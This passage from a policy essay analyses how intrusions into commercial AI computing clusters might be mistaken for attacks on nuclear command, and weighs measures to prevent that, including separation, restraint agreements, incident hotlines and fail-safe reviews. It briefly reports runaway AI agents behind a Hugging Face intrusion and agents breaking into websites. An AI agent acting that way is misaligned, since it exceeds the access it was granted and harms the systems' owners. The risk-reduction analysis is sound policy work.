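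The record of past intrusions may reveal little about the risk during a crisis, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose researchers have 300 intrusions on file, only two of which were discovered during an acute crisis between nuclear-armed states. Suppose also that an intrusion discovered in such a crisis has a 10 per cent chance of causing a nuclear scare, while one discovered at any other time has none. There would then be an 81 per cent chance that the file contained no scares. If all 300 intrusions had carried a 10 per cent chance, a file with no scares would be almost impossible. The sceptics' evidence is therefore strong against the claim that intrusions are generally dangerous, but weak against the claim that they are dangerous in a nuclear crisis.

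Some sceptics accept an exception of this kind. Lonergan, in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, argues that the secrecy of cyber operations usually gives leaders room to calm down, but that operations may cause inadvertent escalation in the narrow set of conditions where nuclear weapons, conventional weapons and computer networks depend on one another. Threats to nuclear command are the leading example. The exception might cover an AI cluster that filtered missile-warning data, but would not cover one with no role in nuclear command.

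The record may also be incomplete. A government that had briefly feared for its nuclear command would have good reason to keep that secret, both to hide the weakness and to avoid embarrassment. Much of what is known about Solar Sunrise comes from once-secret government documents, even though that case involved only unclassified networks.

However, this reply depends on conditions that nobody has observed, so it could be used to dismiss evidence against almost any fear about a future crisis. It gives a reason not to treat the probability as zero, but no reason to think it is high. Showing that the danger is substantial still requires evidence about the particular cluster, the states involved and what their officials believe.

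Wider use of AI could raise or lower the chance that a cyberattack leads to a military response. Lohn thinks it may increase the number of cyberattacks, and so the chance that one crosses the threshold at which a state responds with force. But if AI also makes hacking easier, states may find it even more attractive to retaliate with cyberattacks instead of military force.

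## Ways to make a misreading less likely

Governments can reduce the danger without knowing how large it is. Most of the available measures would make one or two of the six premises less likely to hold, but would require governments to spend money, forgo some intelligence or give up some secrecy. A few would also slightly increase some other nuclear danger.

### Keeping nuclear command separate

The most direct measure is for nuclear command to share no machines, vendors or staff with a commercial AI cluster. This weakens premise 2, the belief that the cluster has links to nuclear command. If officials know there are no links, they can conclude that an intruder in the cluster threatens only the company's models and perhaps some conventional military work.

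Full separation would be expensive because a warning centre would need its own processors and log-in service, separately built software, and engineers who worked on nothing else. The centre might also detect less. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* points out that pooling conventional and nuclear sensors gives a state more warning data and helps it cope with the loss of a few sensors. A cheaper start would be to separate log-ins and administrator accounts, since an intruder in a cluster could use those soonest.

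Schneider also gives a reason to be wary of separation. In her table, she rates the risk of deliberate nuclear use highest where a separate network depends on a few hubs, because an attacker can be surer of its target. She advises states that worry about deliberate attack to build several overlapping processing centres and command posts, which is the safest and most expensive choice. Strengthening the defences of existing hubs costs less, but it is hard to prove that those defences will hold.

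Her objection is weaker if a state removes only the commercial clusters from the network that carries missile warning. Warning could stay on a military network that also serves conventional forces, which would preserve some of the attacker's uncertainty.

Separation should also make false alarms rarer, because malware would seldom reach nuclear command by accident and a thief would find no commercial models to steal there. But officials would have more reason to take the remaining intrusions into nuclear command seriously.

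### Restraint by the intruder

States could also launch fewer risky operations, which weakens premise 1 because the defender would have less to discover. Acton wants the senior officials who would have to manage an escalation to approve any operation that might cause one. In the United States, these would generally be civilians confirmed by the Senate, and the president would decide on any operation that directly affected another country's nuclear forces or command. Planners would have to offer at least one option that avoided nuclear systems. Analysts who study foreign leaders would help judge how the target might react, because planners generally have no training in this.

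Such precautions make intelligence slower and sometimes poorer. Acton also warns that officials may give too little weight to an unlikely disaster when the benefits of spying are obvious and immediate.

This procedure could easily miss an AI cluster, because an intelligence service that wanted a model's weights might treat the operation as ordinary technology theft and never send it to the president. Planners would need to ask whether the cluster's owner might connect the cluster with nuclear command, even if they saw no connection. They could also tell their hackers to stay out of power and cooling controls and never to try stolen passwords on military systems. These precautions would avoid leaving the most frightening clues, though they would not prove that the intruder was only a thief.

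Acton also suggests that states agree not to hack each other's nuclear forces or command systems. Inspectors could not verify such an agreement, but a state that broke it would risk discovery and retaliation in kind. He expects it to be very difficult to define which systems the agreement covers, since many serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In the meantime, states could assure each other that only a head of state or government may approve such an operation. But a state that had received this assurance and later found malware in its nuclear command might conclude that the rival's leader had personally ordered it.

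Presidents Obama and Xi set a partial precedent in 2015 when they agreed that neither country would hack to steal intellectual property for its companies' commercial advantage. Acton cites a 2018 US counterintelligence assessment that Chinese hacking had fallen since the agreement, and that most of the remaining hacking was aimed at defence contractors and at information technology or communications firms. He takes this as evidence that norms can change behaviour even when compliance is imperfect.

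The precedent is less encouraging for AI clusters, because many of the companies that run them belong to those same two groups. The 2015 agreement also did not ban theft for national security. If a state obeyed a ban on commercial theft, its remaining intrusions into AI clusters would look more military, which could strengthen premise 4, the inference that nuclear command is the real target.

### Whether a rule could cover AI clusters

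An agreement might forbid hacking any cluster that supports nuclear warning or command, without naming the clusters. An intruder could not tell which ones to avoid. To be sure of complying, it would have to stay out of every large cluster, and states that want their rivals' models are unlikely to accept that.

Alternatively, states could declare which AI computing centres are linked to nuclear command. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. A list of computing centres could be harder to check and keep current, because reactors and fuel plants are hard to hide, while a centre's nuclear work may be secret and may end when a contract does.

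Declaring which computing clusters support nuclear command would identify them as targets. A rival that hoped to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear could use the list to avoid those clusters, but one planning a disabling strike could use it to find them. Governments would also be tempted to list purely commercial clusters to protect them from spies, and rivals would then stop believing the list.

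Declaring only the clusters that have no nuclear role would only partly solve the problem. If a country declared 18 of its 20 large clusters, it would draw attention to the other two. It could hide those two by also leaving some harmless clusters off the list, but it would then lose the reassurance that declaring the harmless ones provides.

Premise 2, however, concerns what the defender believes, so a secret list showing the defender's own leaders which clusters have nuclear tasks could correct a mistaken belief without telling a rival anything. To protect clusters that do have such a task, a state would do better to move the task to a military site that its rivals already know about. A general ban on hacking nuclear command would then cover the work without mentioning AI.

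### Whether a known ladder of AI sabotage would help

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their ladder of sabotage known in advance, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack on an AI project. If everyone knew that states sabotaged AI projects, a defender would have another explanation for an intrusion into a computing cluster, which would weaken premise 4.

The benefit of a ladder may be small, because officials may suspect sabotage where they would otherwise have suspected theft. In the earlier example of a crisis with invented numbers, the probability of a nuclear aim was 54 per cent after the intruder tried to enter military systems. Moving 20 percentage points of the initial probability from theft to AI sabotage lowers that only to about 52 per cent. If analysts instead halved the initial probability of a nuclear aim, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, because they knew that sabotage was practised,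 the result would fall to about 36 per cent. A ladder therefore helps mainly if it makes officials less likely to expect preparation against nuclear command in the first place.

If AI sabotage were a known practice, it would also give cover to intruders with other targets. A state preparing to disable nuclear command could enter through a company's training cluster and leave signs of interest in its cooling system. A defender who found the intruder's software might assume that the AI project was the target and stop looking. Once defenders learned of this trick, signs of AI sabotage would reassure them less. More sabotage would also mean more intrusions for engineers to find during a crisis.

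The ladder does little to address premise 3, the difficulty of telling theft from preparation to attack, because officials cannot match an intrusion to a rung until they know what the intruder's software is for. A saboteur who wants the damage to look like an ordinary fault also cannot announce which rung it has reached.

States may well learn to sabotage AI before they agree on how to interpret such sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres a "tame" problem, because it has clear boundaries and a clear test of success. They call defining thresholds and signalling intent a "wicked" problem, because it is open-ended and each attempted solution may create new difficulties.

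An escalation ladder would be more useful if it included limits. States could say, for example, that they would never extend action against an AI project from a computing cluster into military networks. If the defender believed that promise, an intrusion that stayed in the cluster would be somewhat less alarming, and an attempt to enter military networks would be a clearer warning.

### Talks and the incident channel

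Officials are less likely to assume the worst about an intrusion if they have already discussed such cases with the other side. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), a three-year study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, aimed to give American and Chinese experts an unclassified basis for that discussion. According to the South China Morning Post, the study found that both countries underestimated the risk and had no effective mechanism to stop a cyberattack on nuclear systems from escalating into conflict.

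Perkovich and Levite of Carnegie, who co-wrote the study, argued in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) that neither government needed to wait for the other before acting. They also wanted the two countries' leaders to have "adult conversations" about what more they could do. Such talks would mainly weaken premise 4. They would cost little, but each side may reveal which of its systems it worries about.

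In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not mention intrusions, but it bears on premise 6, the dangerous step. Some teams in the war games responded to a vulnerable command system by planning to let machines launch weapons automatically. If a state keeps to the 2024 statement, someone will at least have a chance to ask whether a computer fault is really an attack. However, the promise is easy to make, and neither side can check that the other is keeping it.

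The newest measure is a communication channel for AI incidents, which the White House announced on 25 September 2026 after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement, which refers to "super intelligence" incidents, and the Chinese one, which refers to AI incidents.

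It was unclear when the US-China channel for AI incidents would start or what kinds of incident it would cover. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, says it was also unclear what information the two sides would share. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups before the summit. These examples don't include a government spying on its rival.

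Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different incidents in mind. The consultant Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Software that quietly copied files from a cluster would not meet Chan's standard. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. In the invented standoff, nobody yet knows whether nuclear command is affected, so Sisson's rule would have to cover incidents that might affect it.

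Triolo told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel could remain useful in a tense period, but its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

Progress since September has been mostly diplomatic. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer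 China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for more communication about AI safety risks. There is no public sign yet that the channel is working.

That same day the two presidents and Russia's President Putin issued a joint declaration. The three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace'*. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the declaration set no deadline or format. If the talks take place, they may suit this problem better than the AI channel, because diplomats could discuss what governments deliberately do to each other's nuclear command.

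### What a hotline message could convey

A message should change the defender's estimate only if a state preparing a strike would be less likely to send it than one that is not. A simple denial or a claim of "We are only spying" should not change the estimate, because an attacker would say the same.

The intruder would be more convincing if it gave up its access by listing the infected machines, explaining how the software got in and helping to remove it. Engineers could check each detail, and a state that needed the access for an attack would be reluctant to lose it. However, the intruder might give up its access to the AI cluster and keep a more important foothold elsewhere. Its intelligence service would also object to exposing methods it was using against other targets.

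If the intruder was a company's runaway AI agent, the rival government could send the defender the times of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used and the passwords it took. The message would be most believable if it arrived before the defender found anything, since a cover story usually comes after discovery. But a government can send this warning only if it knows about the agent. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion until a week or more after it happened.

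The defender could also use the channel to say that it has found the software and is disconnecting the cluster, and that any missiles the rival sees leaving their bases are moving as a precaution. The rival would then be less likely to mistake the movement for preparation to attack. The defender would not need to reveal whether the cluster had a nuclear role, but the intruder would learn that it had been caught and might destroy evidence.

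A message alone would do little to ease the defender's fear of a disabling strike soon (premise 5). Since such a strike would also need missiles or bombs, the rival could support its message by visibly keeping its bombers on the ground. The defender might believe the message partly because this step would weaken the rival's position in the standoff.

### Preparation by the target

The defending state can take some of the most useful steps without a rival's cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These independent, periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems aim to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI may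 undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

NTI also notes that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. If a review included both groups, they could trace any connections between each large cluster and nuclear command, including those through update systems, log-in services and repair staff. For this problem, the most useful result would be a list of clusters with no nuclear role, which officials could check within minutes of learning about an intrusion.

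Such a list would make premise 2 less likely to hold. Using the invented figures, the whole chain had a probability of about 10 per cent when premises 2 and 4 each had a 50 per cent chance of holding. If the list cut premise 2's chance to 10 per cent and changed nothing else, the chain's probability would fall to about 2 per cent.

One drawback of the review is that companies would have to open their records to outsiders. It would also produce a list of every connection to nuclear command, which would be valuable to foreign spies, so the state would need to guard the list as closely as the systems it described. The list could go out of date when a company moved processors or signed a new contract. An outdated list might be worse than none if it led leaders to believe wrongly that a cluster had no connection to nuclear command.

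Faster forensics would weaken premise 3. After the SolarWinds intrusion, investigators sometimes lacked the records they needed. Companies with military contracts could store copies of their logs where an intruder could not alter them, and agree in advance how quickly government analysts could see them. They could also keep an AI model ready on separate machines, as Hugging Face did, to help with the analysis. These measures would cost money, and customers might object to the government seeing records of their activity. Even when faster forensics showed what the software had done, it would not always reveal its owner's intent.

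A backup would let leaders wait for the investigators. Schneider recommends preparing manual operations as well as spreading work across a network, so that nuclear systems lose their functions gradually instead of all at once. If officers could still check warning data by older methods, officials could disconnect a suspect cluster without fearing that they would miss an attack. This weakens premises 5 and 6, but the armed forces would have to pay for equipment and training they might never need.

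States can also reduce what an intruder could learn. Acton suggests that armed forces that track their mobile nuclear weapons after dispersal consider stopping, so that nobody could steal the locations. A less drastic rule would keep such data out of commercial clusters and companies' training data. An intruder who copied everything there would then have nothing to guide a strike, but military analysts would have to do without some of the best commercial tools.

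In the hypothetical standoff, the head of government could learn from an up-to-date list by evening whether the satellite-image contract had any part in nuclear warning. Engineers would need longer to find out whether anyone had misused the shared log-in system.
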